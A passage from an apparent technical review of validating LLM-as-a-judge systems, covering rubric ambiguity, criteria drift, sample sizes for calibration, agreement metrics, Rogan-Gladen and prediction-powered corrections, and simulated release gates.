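| Critical analysis | 513 | 143 | 27.9% |
| Comparison | 597 | 118 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 4 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 12 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 600 | 21.5% |

The figure for critical analysis, which asks a judge to assess things like strengths and limitations, is based on a reasonable sample, but the figure for quantitative criteria is based on 30 verdicts on just ten criteria, each applied to three systems. The 11 disagreements among those verdicts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 54%. Enumeration has an even smaller sample. The table therefore doesn't show that judges are bad with numbers. Rao and Callison-Burch also caution that it doesn't show that rewriting the disputed criteria would help.

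In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini passed a criterion that Claude failed. If the disagreements came from random misreadings of the criteria, the split should be closer to even. The judges seem instead to have applied different thresholds for how much is enough to pass, which a yes-or-no criterion can easily leave unspecified. Nobody independently checked the disputed verdicts, so it is unknown whether Gemini was too lenient or Claude too strict.

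A criterion for partial credit can be less clear than it looks. Rao and Callison-Burch also had Gemini grade chemistry exam answers. It matched the human graders on 31 of 32 answers for one criterion, but on only 5 of 32 for another, which gave credit for partly explaining a relationship. Gemini tended to give this credit where the human graders hadn't. The rubric had a separate criterion for a full explanation, so Gemini may have counted full explanations as partial ones too.

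Some evidence also suggests that a criterion's wording predicts the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which has nearly the same title as the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, reports that a statistical probe could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. Part of this may not reflect a flaw in the judges, since some criteria are easy to meet and their wording shows it. The paper doesn't establish that the wording causes the verdicts, but its result gives rubric writers a reason to test several versions of a criterion before relying on one.

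### Criteria that change during grading

All these studies treat the rubric as finished before grading starts, but *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it often isn't. In the study, nine people who built products with language models used a tool for designing automated checks. The task was to extract named entities, such as companies and people, from 100 tweets. Participants gave outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool looked for checks that matched their grades.

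The participants kept changing their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants initially failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. Another, unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

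One participant twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. More generally, labels from the start and the end of a session can reflect two different standards, and a judge model can't match both.

The study was small, with nine people working on a borrowed task, and the tool relied on GPT-4, which is now old. But the finding is about how people grade, so newer models don't make it obsolete. One participant wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. That seems sensible, as does regrading the early outputs once the criteria have settled.

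### More than one reasonable label

Sometimes a grader thinks that two verdicts are both reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that the usual practice of asking for one label hides this. They propose asking graders for a "response set" of every label they consider reasonable.

Suppose ten people must label a comment as toxic or not toxic, and six choose "toxic". Those six may be sure that it is toxic and the other four sure that it isn't, or all ten may think that either label is defensible and six happened to pick "toxic". The votes are the same in both cases, but a moderator who wants to remove anything that people could reasonably call toxic has the support of six people in the first case and all ten in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, single labels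 reveal graders' response sets (all the labels they consider defensible) only if the instructions tell graders what to do when several labels seem right.

The validation method can change which judge a company picks. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating judges against single labels could select one that performed as much as 31% worse than the judge selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, the best judge for one toxicity task ranked second to last when validated against single labels.

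The datasets didn't include human response sets, so the researchers simulated them under a range of assumptions. The 31% therefore shows how badly the usual method can perform, and a typical loss would be smaller.

Their simplest recommendation is to add a "maybe" option and tell graders to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets. A team that already has single labels can collect both single labels and response sets for a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as a full set. The gate's owner can then decide what happens to the ambiguous cases. A gate against weapons instructions might block every "maybe", while one for advertising copy might let them through.

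### How far finer criteria and stated trade-offs help

An obvious response to these problems is to write better rubrics. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, describe a move from single overall scores to "atomic" criteria, which a judge uses to check whether something is true of an output rather than to rate how good it is. They argue that splitting a standard into items that a judge can verify separately makes grading more reliable. A rubric that also states how to combine the items should leave much less to dispute.

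Stated trade-offs clearly help prevent unsupported winners. GPT-6.1-sol picked 176 without an explicit rule and none with one. Stated trade-offs do less to increase the number of cases decided. Pan and colleagues studied 30,425 human comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset with four criteria. In 78% of them, one response won without any trade-off, so the missing weights mattered in at most about a fifth. Requiring each criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight settled another 2.5% of the comparisons. In these, the verdict contradicted the person's overall preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% where no trade-off was needed.

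They also inferred the weights from up to four of each MultiPref evaluator's past choices. This settled another 2.3% of comparisons, but 16 of the 106 new verdicts they could check were wrong. For two of the 80 evaluators, no set of weights could reproduce even those few choices, so people don't always judge by a stable formula.

The evidence for finer criteria is more mixed. Han and Kim found that presenting the original rubric as a list of smaller criteria slightly reduced agreement among judges on the summaries and the medical conversations, and didn't bring their judgments closer to people's on any dataset. They also summarise earlier research in which examples, extra context and separate judgments for each criterion tended to help, while more complicated rubrics did harm. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry test, adding five graded answers to the prompt modestly raised the judge's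 accuracy, from 78.0% to 80.7%. It corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong.

Small criteria can also introduce their own errors. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had asked follow-up questions and should therefore fail, but then marked the criterion as met.

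The reply is right about missing weights but only partly right about the rest. In MultiPref, the large disagreements appeared where no trade-off was necessary, so they came from how people understood the criteria. More precise wording might reduce these disagreements, but somebody has to check it against human labels, because agreement among judges won't show whether it has worked.

Precision also has a drawback. The Korean essay rubric gave full marks for spelling if errors stayed below 1% of words, and all 72 ratings of the models' essays received full marks. Spelling and appropriate register together accounted for 45% of the models' lead over the students, while the readers barely agreed on who wrote more natural Korean.

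## How a judge is validated, and what theory says its verdicts can show

A team estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human-labelled outputs, so the reliability of those estimates depends on how many outputs were labelled and how they were chosen. Much of the theory comes from epidemiology, where researchers have long had to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test.

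### Collecting and labelling the cases

Zeloni and colleagues don't let a judge influence release decisions in a new area of business until somebody has tested it on outputs from that area. The test cases should be real outputs, since people who invent examples tend to include the mistakes they already know about. Two people independently label each output acceptable or unacceptable, and then the team settles their disagreements. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict or know which version of the system wrote the output, because either could sway them.

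The team should also record how often the two people agreed before it resolved their differences, because this limits how closely the judge can be expected to agree with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used human agreement as its benchmark. Its human annotators had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801, and the judge models it classed as human-like scored between 0.781 and 0.816. Such a judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, but it may still make mistakes that no person would.

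Zeloni and colleagues ask for at least 30 cases for a rough check and at least 100 before the judge can affect decisions. At least 30% of the cases must come from the rarer class, which is usually the unacceptable outputs. If only 1% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain about one bad output, which is too few to estimate how many the judge misses.

Adding extra bad outputs doesn't distort the measured specificity, as long as they resemble the bad outputs the gate will receive in use. The protocol also deliberately includes borderline cases, which help to find a judge's weaknesses. But the judge will probably get a higher share of these wrong than of ordinary outputs, which would make the measured error rates too high unless the team weights the cases by how common they are in use.

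*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, shows how to weight human labels when the sample contains a disproportionate number of disagreements between judges. Its two judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, disagreed on 252 of 3,000 responses. One of the researchers labelled those 252 and another 252 on which the judges had agreed, without seeing either judge's verdicts. Disagreements made up half of the labelled cases but only 8.4% of all responses, so the study weighted each group by its share of all responses.

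DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%, but when they disagreed with the human, DeepSeek tended to be stricter and Claude more lenient. A gate built on Claude would have more false passes, and switching from DeepSeek to Claude raised the tested models' scores by four to fifteen points. The study relied on a single labeller, so nobody could tell how many of the disagreements were the human's mistakes.

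### Keeping tuning and testing apart

Most teams improve a judge by reading its mistakes and editing the prompt. They can't then use the same cases to measure how good it is. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, counts even informal adjustments as cheating, because the judge comes to fit the labelled cases and makes fewer errors on them than it will on other cases.

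Choosing among judges causes the same problem. Suppose ten judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. On 100 cases, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average, through luck alone. A team that reports the best judge's score will overstate that judge's accuracy by about six points on average, even if it hasn't edited anything.

The remedy is to split the labelled cases before anyone looks at them. The team tunes the judge on one part, then freezes the model version, rubric, prompt and pass mark, and runs the judge once on the other part. Zeloni and colleagues tie the report to that exact configuration. If the judge model changes, the report no longer counts and the team has to validate again. Companies that host models sometimes change them without notice, so a team may have to repeat the validation even if it has changed nothing itself.

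Repeating the validation takes less work than the first round because the human labels describe the outputs and don't depend on the judge, so the team can reuse the old cases to test a new judge. But if the team does this many times and keeps whichever judge scores best, the test cases have become tuning cases, and it needs fresh ones to validate the judge it chose.

Zeloni and colleagues also phase in the judge's authority. At first its verdicts can only send a case to a person. They can block a release once the validation results are good and precise enough, meaning that the lower end of the confidence interval meets a set minimum and the interval is no wider than a set maximum.

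### What a clean record on 30 or 100 cases means

Suppose a calibration set has 30 cases, nine of them (30%) bad outputs, and the judge catches all nine. Its measured miss rate is zero, but a judge that misses 34% of bad outputs would still catch nine in a row about 2.5% of the time, so the usual 95% interval for the miss rate extends up to 34%. If the set has 100 cases and the judge catches all 30 bad outputs, the upper limit falls to about 12%.

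| Unacceptable outputs in the set, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible (exact 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 9 | 34% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.2% |

The 100-case standard therefore rules out a terrible judge, but it isn't enough for a gate against weapons instructions. To show that a judge misses fewer than 1% of bad outputs, a team would need to test it on about 370 bad outputs and find no misses. One or two misses also widen the interval quickly. If the judge misses three of 30, the interval for its miss rate runs from 2% to 27%.

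The method of computing the interval also matters. Zeloni and colleagues use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing cases and measures how much the result varies. If the judge caught all nine bad outputs, every resample will also show a perfect record, and the interval will run from 100% to 100%. Arawjo simulated small evaluations, found bootstrap intervals too narrow almost everywhere, and strongly advises against them below 100 cases. An exact interval, or the Wilson interval that Arawjo recommends for pass-or-fail data, avoids this problem.

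Published validations often fall short of this. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) used a judge to filter test questions and checked it on 15 accepted and 15 rejected cases. The judge agreed with people on 70% of them, but with so few cases, the true agreement rate for an even mix of accepted and rejected cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. A sample chosen by the judge's verdict lets a team estimate how often an acceptance is right. To estimate what share of bad outputs get through, the team also needs to know what share of all outputs the judge accepts.

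*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on 292 human-labelled attempts to reconcile conflicting changes to a program. The judge passed 64.6% of the acceptable attempts and none of the unacceptable ones, and the paper concluded that its passes can be trusted. Only unacceptable attempts can produce a false pass, so how strongly the result supports that conclusion depends on how many of the 292 were unacceptable. In a separate blind sample, a variant of the judge passed two of four unacceptable attempts. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but the two false passes are a good reason not to assume from the earlier result that the method never passes unacceptable attempts.

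Rubrics with many criteria can make a calibration set look larger than it is. If people label 100 outputs on ten criteria each, the team has 1,000 labels, but a judge that misreads one output may get several of its criteria wrong. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) therefore recommends computing the uncertainty from whole outputs, because treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent understates it.

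### Choosing a measure of agreement

Researchers summarise a judge's performance with several numbers, some of which can change even when the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge passes 90% of acceptable outputs and fails 70% of unacceptable ones. The table gives its scores on two calibration sets with different shares of unacceptable outputs.

| Measure | 30% unacceptable | 5% unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
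| Accuracy | 84% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label. It rises here because the judge is correct more often on acceptable outputs than on unacceptable ones, and the second set has more acceptable outputs.

Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. In the first set the people accept 70% of outputs and the judge passes 72%, so by chance they would agree on 0.70 × 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.28, or 58.8%. They actually agree on 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or 0.61. In the second set chance agreement is 83.3%, which leaves the judge much less room to beat chance.

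The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of verdicts, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0. It equals the correct passes times the correct fails, minus the false passes times the false fails, all divided by the square root of the product of four totals: outputs the people accepted, outputs they rejected, outputs the judge passed and outputs it failed. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which here is 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60. Each rate uses only the outputs people accepted or only those they rejected, so J doesn't depend on how common bad outputs are.

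AUROC needs a judge that gives a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable output scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It helps in choosing a judge before anyone has set the pass mark. Once the mark is fixed, a high AUROC can be misleading, because a judge may rank outputs well and still have a pass mark that is too high or too low.

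Accuracy is a poor measure of a gate when few outputs are bad. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used language models to look for faulty items in BLiMP, a test made of paired sentences. Faulty pairs made up 5.5% of the total, but a panel of models flagged only 1.7% of all pairs. The models found between 9% and 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single human judge found 47%. The panel was right about most pairs only because most pairs were fine. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found a similar pattern in agreement between judges. In some categories, raw agreement was high but a kappa-style score, which corrects for chance agreement, was near or below zero.

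Several agreement statistics can also look like independent support when they are not. Rao and Callison-Burch, who surveyed how 24 papers report agreement, point out that the Matthews correlation, the phi coefficient, and the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are all equal on pass-or-fail verdicts. Cohen's kappa adds a little information because it falls below the Matthews correlation when the judge passes a different share of outputs than people do. A gap between the two therefore shows that the judge is generally too lenient or too strict. Neither number shows which, so Rao and Callison-Burch ask researchers to publish all four counts from the two-by-two table.

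They also ask researchers to report how they handled cases where the judge declined to answer. Counting those cases as fails hides the judge's uncertainty. If a team instead drops 20 such cases from a set of 100, the judge's agreement on the other 80 isn't comparable with another judge's agreement on all 100.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for J as the main number for choosing a judge. They object to kappa because it corrects for chance, which is unnecessary when the correct answer is known, and because it drops sharply when one class is rare. They prefer to report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order as J. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy led to the judge that best ranked models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy.

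Using J also means accepting a particular weighting of misses against false flags. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 outputs are violations. Judge A misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 133 harmless outputs, while judge B misses 36 and wrongly flags 69. A scores higher on J, and B scores higher on accuracy. Choosing A means 16 fewer misses and 64 more false flags, so A is better for a runtime gate only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false flag. Accuracy weights the two errors equally, while J weights a miss about 11 times as heavily because there are about 11 harmless outputs for every violation.

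A binary gate therefore needs sensitivity and specificity reported separately, each with an interval, and its owner has to weigh false passes against false failures. J is useful for comparing versions of a system because it directly affects how large the differences between them appear.

### The pass rate an imperfect judge reports

Suppose a share T of all outputs is truly acceptable. The judge passes some of these correctly, and they make up T × sensitivity of all outputs. It also passes some unacceptable outputs by mistake, which make up (1 − T) × (1 − specificity). The pass rate it reports is the sum:

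reported rate = T × sensitivity + (1 − T) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for T gives the correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that Lee and colleagues apply to judge models:

T = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of a system's outputs. On the calibration set, its sensitivity was 0.96 and its specificity 0.25, meaning it passed 96% of acceptable outputs and 75% of unacceptable ones. The true share of acceptable outputs is then (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.21, or about 71%. Of every 100 outputs, about 29 are unacceptable, and the judge passes about 21 of those, so about 24% of the outputs it passes are unacceptable.

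The result is also very sensitive to the judge's measured error rates. If the specificity were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the true rate would be 0.10 / 0.16, or 62.5%, and a third of the passed outputs would be bad. With 30 bad outputs in the calibration set, we can't tell whether the specificity is 0.20 or 0.25.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the team has 10,000 judged outputs and a calibration set of 140 human-labeled ones. In the calibration set, the judge passed 96 of the 100 acceptable outputs and failed 10 of the 40 unacceptable ones. Their formula gives an interval from about 54% to 97%. Judging a million more outputs would hardly narrow it, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 140 human labels. When they tested the method on real preference votes between chatbots, their 95% intervals contained the true value 95–99% of the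 time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The uncertainty is so large because the correction divides by J. The judge in the example has a J of 0.21, so if one system is truly 10 points better than another, its verdicts show a difference of only 2.1 points. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies both that difference and any error in it by almost five.

With a poor judge, a team may get a better estimate of the pass rate from its human labels alone. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, when a system's true pass rate is 50%, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right more than 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone. At a true pass rate of 90%, the judge must be right about 93% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on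 an easier benchmark.

The correction adjusts the rate but not individual verdicts, so the team can estimate that about 21 of the 90 passed outputs are bad but cannot identify which ones. That may be enough for a release gate, which needs only the total, but a runtime gate will still let those bad answers through to users.

### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, statisticians introduced another correction, prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge scores every output, and people label a random sample. The team subtracts the people's average on that sample from the judge's average on it, then subtracts the difference from the judge's overall average. If the judge passes 90% of 10,000 outputs, and on a random 200 it passes 180 while the people accept 143, it has overstated the sample's pass rate by 18.5 percentage points. The corrected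 overall rate is 71.5%.

A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get. If the verdicts correlate only weakly with the human labels, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples when the labelled cases are a random sample. For pass-or-fail data, they show that PPI++ at its best weight is as precise as any method can be with the same information.

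Arawjo gives a formula for how much the judge helps. Let r be the correlation between the judge and the people, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is the Matthews correlation. The human labels are then worth

labels / (1 − r² × (1 − labels / total outputs))

Suppose the team labels 100 of 10,000 outputs. With the earlier judge, whose Matthews correlation was 0.61, the 100 labels are worth about 159. With the judge that passes three-quarters of bad outputs, r² is 0.10 and the same labels are worth about 111. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

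Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference goes wrong when the calibration set has a different share of acceptable outputs from the outputs being assessed. This matters for anyone who follows Zeloni and colleagues' advice to include plenty of bad outputs. If half the calibration set is bad, the same judge passes 85.5% of it and people accept 50%, a difference of 35.5 points. Subtracting that difference from the judge's 90% pass rate on the outputs being assessed gives 54.5%, although the true rate is 71%.

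The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 71%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix of good and bad outputs. The right method therefore depends on how the team chose its labelled cases. Prediction-powered inference suits a random sample, and the Rogan–Gladen correction suits a set enriched with bad outputs. A team can also keep a random sample for estimating rates and a separate enriched set for finding out what the judge misses.

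### High agreement and false findings

Many researchers skip the correction if the judge agrees well with people, and Arawjo shows why this is unsafe. Arawjo used 860 student essays on four topics, and trained human raters had given the topics almost equal scores. Six judge models scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged the six scores. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, the judges agreed with the human ratings at a kappa of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial".

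A standard test for a difference between the topics gave a p-value of 0.00019 on the judges' scores, which would normally count as very strong evidence. On the human scores the p-value was 0.47, which is no evidence of a difference. The judges overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. Errors this small hardly affect a measure of overall agreement, but with hundreds of essays they look like a real difference. After a prediction-powered correction, the p-value was 0.31.

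In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90. A judge with little random error gives very consistent scores, so even a small bias can produce a false finding. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but in one simulated case with a kappa of 0.81, the false-finding rate was still about 37%, when it should have been 5%.

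A judge that agrees well with people overall can still be wrong about which of two versions is better. If it favors long answers and the new version writes longer ones, the release gate may show an improvement that people wouldn't see.

### Testing whether failures stay below a limit

A release gate often has to determine only whether a system's failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The test assumes that the system fails too often and certifies it only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough.

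Suppose at most 10% of a system's outputs may be unacceptable. In a calibration set, the judge fails 54 of 60 unacceptable outputs (90%) and 7 of 140 acceptable ones (5%). For a system exactly at the limit, we should expect the judge to fail 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 13.5% of outputs.

The test then lowers that figure to allow for chance, including the chance that the calibration set made the judge look more accurate than it is. With 10,000 judged outputs and a 5% risk of certifying a system that is at the limit, the cutoff is about 10.6%. A system with a true failure rate of about 6.6% has a 50% chance of passing. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, a system with a true failure rate of 9.3% would have the same chance. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "oracle gap".

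In this example, over 90% of the uncertainty comes from the 140 acceptable outputs. When failures are rare, nearly all outputs are acceptable, so a small error in the estimated false-fail rate has a large effect. If a team adds labels only for bad outputs, it will learn more about what the judge misses but hardly improve the test.

The test shows the judge's error rates, so a team can see why a system failed and whether a better judge would help. But in experiments by Feng and colleagues, versions of prediction-powered inference usually certified more of the systems that deserved certification. The 5% risk guarantee is also only approximate, because its proof relies on large samples. Feng and colleagues warn that it may be less precise when calibration sets are extremely small or failures are rare, which is a drawback for safety gates.

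### Calibration borrowed from another model

All of these corrections assume that the judge errs at the same rate on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. The assumption is tempting because it lets a team save money by labelling only one version's outputs, measuring the judge's error rates once, and reusing them for every later version.

Suppose, for example, that the old version's answers are right 80% of the time, and the judge grades them with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge passes 78% of them, and the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true 80%. The new version is right only 75% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.4 while its sensitivity stays at 0.9. The judge now passes 82.5% of answers, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives (0.825 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 87.5%. The new version is five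 points worse, but the corrected scores put it 7.5 points ahead. The raw scores put it only 4.5 points ahead, so the correction made the error larger.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this reversal in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and two other models judged the answers. On biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate:

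| Method | Gemma's lead, judged by Mistral Large | Gemma's lead, judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared calibration, the 95% intervals for both judges lay entirely below zero, so the method identified the wrong model as better with high confidence. The judges were much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's; Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but it made the Rogan–Gladen intervals too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large, the interval ran from about −64 to +53 points. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated the size of the difference.

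Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values with an interval. In biology, the problem was clear from this check. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, but shared calibration still put Qwen six to nine points ahead with high confidence when the two models were practically tied. An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't prove that two models can safely share a calibration.

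Two versions of one product are usually more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so sharing calibration between them is reasonable after a small change to a prompt. The case for sharing is weaker when a company switches to a new model, which is when it most needs the gate. Labelling a fresh random sample from each major version costs more, but it is the only direct way to find out whether the judge's errors have changed.

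### A simulated release gate

Even with a perfect judge, a release gate can make the wrong decision because it has too few test cases. Zeloni and colleagues simulated this with their own gate. The old version passed 86.5% of cases on average, and in three separate scenarios the new version was five points worse, no different, or five points better. They ran each scenario 1,000 times at each of five test sizes between 20 and 200 cases.

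They compared the gate with a simple rule that ships the new version if its observed pass rate is no more than three points below the old one's. Their gate estimates the probability that the new version's true pass rate is more than three points lower. For each group of cases, it starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely and then updates on the results, so 18 passes out of 20 give an estimate of about 86% with a wide spread. It then repeatedly draws plausible pass rates for both versions and counts how often the new one's is more than three points lower.

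In the simulation it made 121 such draws for each comparison. A probability of 80% or more blocks the release, one of at least 40% but below 80% sends it to a person, and anything lower lets it through.

| Test cases per version | Worse version shipped: simple rule | Worse version shipped: their gate | Unchanged version held back: simple rule | Unchanged version held back: their gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
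| 20 | 42% | 33% | 40% | 49% |
| 100 | 38% | 30% | 23% | 30% |
| 200 | 29% | 22% | 18% | 24% |

Across all five test sizes, the gate shipped 22–35% of the worse versions, compared with 29–42% for the simple rule. But it raised more false alarms, holding back 24–49% of versions that hadn't changed, compared with 18–44% for the simple rule. It was also slightly slower to ship real improvements. Most of the false alarms went to a person instead of being blocked outright, so they mainly took up reviewers' time.

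For the sizes in the table, safety and false alarms rise by similar amounts, about six to nine points each. This suggests that the gate is mostly more cautious, and not much better at telling worse versions from unchanged ones. A second setting supports this reading. When Zeloni and colleagues sent cases to a person only at a probability of 50% or more, the gate shipped 30–44% of the worse versions, sometimes more than the simple rule did.

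Adding test cases would help more than refining the rule. An ordinary significance test would need roughly 660 cases per version to detect a fall from 86.5% to 81.5% four times out of five. The simulation also left out the judge's errors. With a J of 0.6, a true fall of five points appears as a fall of three, which both rules are designed to allow.

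## Controlled tests of judges against reference labels

In controlled tests of sensitivity and specificity, judges often recognise good outputs far more reliably than bad ones. The size of the gap depends on the task, the model and how much of the evidence the judge can see.

### Feedback on faulty student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14, including its own, as valid or invalid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, counting an item as invalid if it suggested a wrong correction or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

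Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also passed the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of it and still have high overall accuracy. A judge that passes 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones agrees with people 90.7% of the time and reports a pass rate of 94.4%, less than two percentage points above the true rate. A team using it as a release gate might never notice a problem, but as a runtime gate it would let three-quarters of the invalid feedback reach students.

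### Voting rules and a regression on human labels

Jain and colleagues then combined the 14 judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The table gives the largest error across the six models whose feedback people had labelled, except in the last row, which gives the average error on models left out of the fitting.

| Method | Error in the estimated share of valid feedback |
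|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Rejection by any four judges, after the same repair | 2.8 points |
| Regression with human labels for five models | 1.2 points |

Most of the improvement in majority voting came from recovering missing verdicts, not from better judgement. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, often because a judge had miscopied the feedback or line number. The majority rule required eight votes for "valid", so a missing vote counted against the feedback. Matching the miscopied replies to the right items cut the missing share to 3.5% and the largest error by ten points.

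The four-vote rule caught 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and passed 95.5% of valid feedback. Its estimates of how much feedback was invalid were good partly because its errors cancelled out. Among 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, it would pass about 52 invalid items and reject about 42 valid ones, so the number it rejected would be close to the number that were invalid. The rule is much better at estimating the amount of invalid feedback than at identifying which items are invalid. No voting rule could have caught all the invalid items, because 26% of them passed every judge.

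The regression applies the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction to every pair of judge and model at once. With 14 models judging 14 models, there are 196 pass rates and 42 unknowns, and the regression finds the values of the unknowns that best fit the pass rates. Without human labels, its error was high, at 15.8 points, because judges that share a bias agree on wrong answers. With labels for one model's feedback, it matched the best voting rule, and with labels for five, its average error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points.

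Like a shared calibration set, this method assumes that a judge's error rates don't depend on which model wrote the feedback. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. It held well enough for their six models, but that is a small group, tested on a single task.

### A cheap judge with flawless-looking output

A bad judge can be hard to spot from its replies. Zeloni and colleagues tested two OpenAI models as judges on RAGBench, a public collection of questions, retrieved documents and answers. Each model judged the same 1,200 cases, 100 from each of 12 datasets, on whether the answer was supported by the documents.

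The cheap model, gpt-4.1-nano, had an AUROC of 0.603, only a little better than guessing, while the stronger gpt-4o scored 0.783. The cheap model's replies were all in the right format and its explanations were plausible, so a team that read a sample would probably have been reassured. Changing its pass mark didn't help much, since no mark between 0.1 and 0.9 gave a Matthews correlation above 0.17.

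The stronger judge's performance varied widely between subjects. With a pass mark of 0.8, its Matthews correlation was 0.618 on the MS MARCO dataset and 0.040 on EManual. Each figure is based on 100 cases and could be off by up to about 0.2, which is too little to explain the difference.

A judge can also do poorly either because its pass mark is in the wrong place or because it ranks answers badly. On DelucionQA, gpt-4o ranked the answers well (AUROC 0.800), but its pass mark was in the wrong place, so its Matthews correlation was only 0.166. On EManual, it ranked them less well (AUROC 0.630), so moving the pass mark would probably help less.

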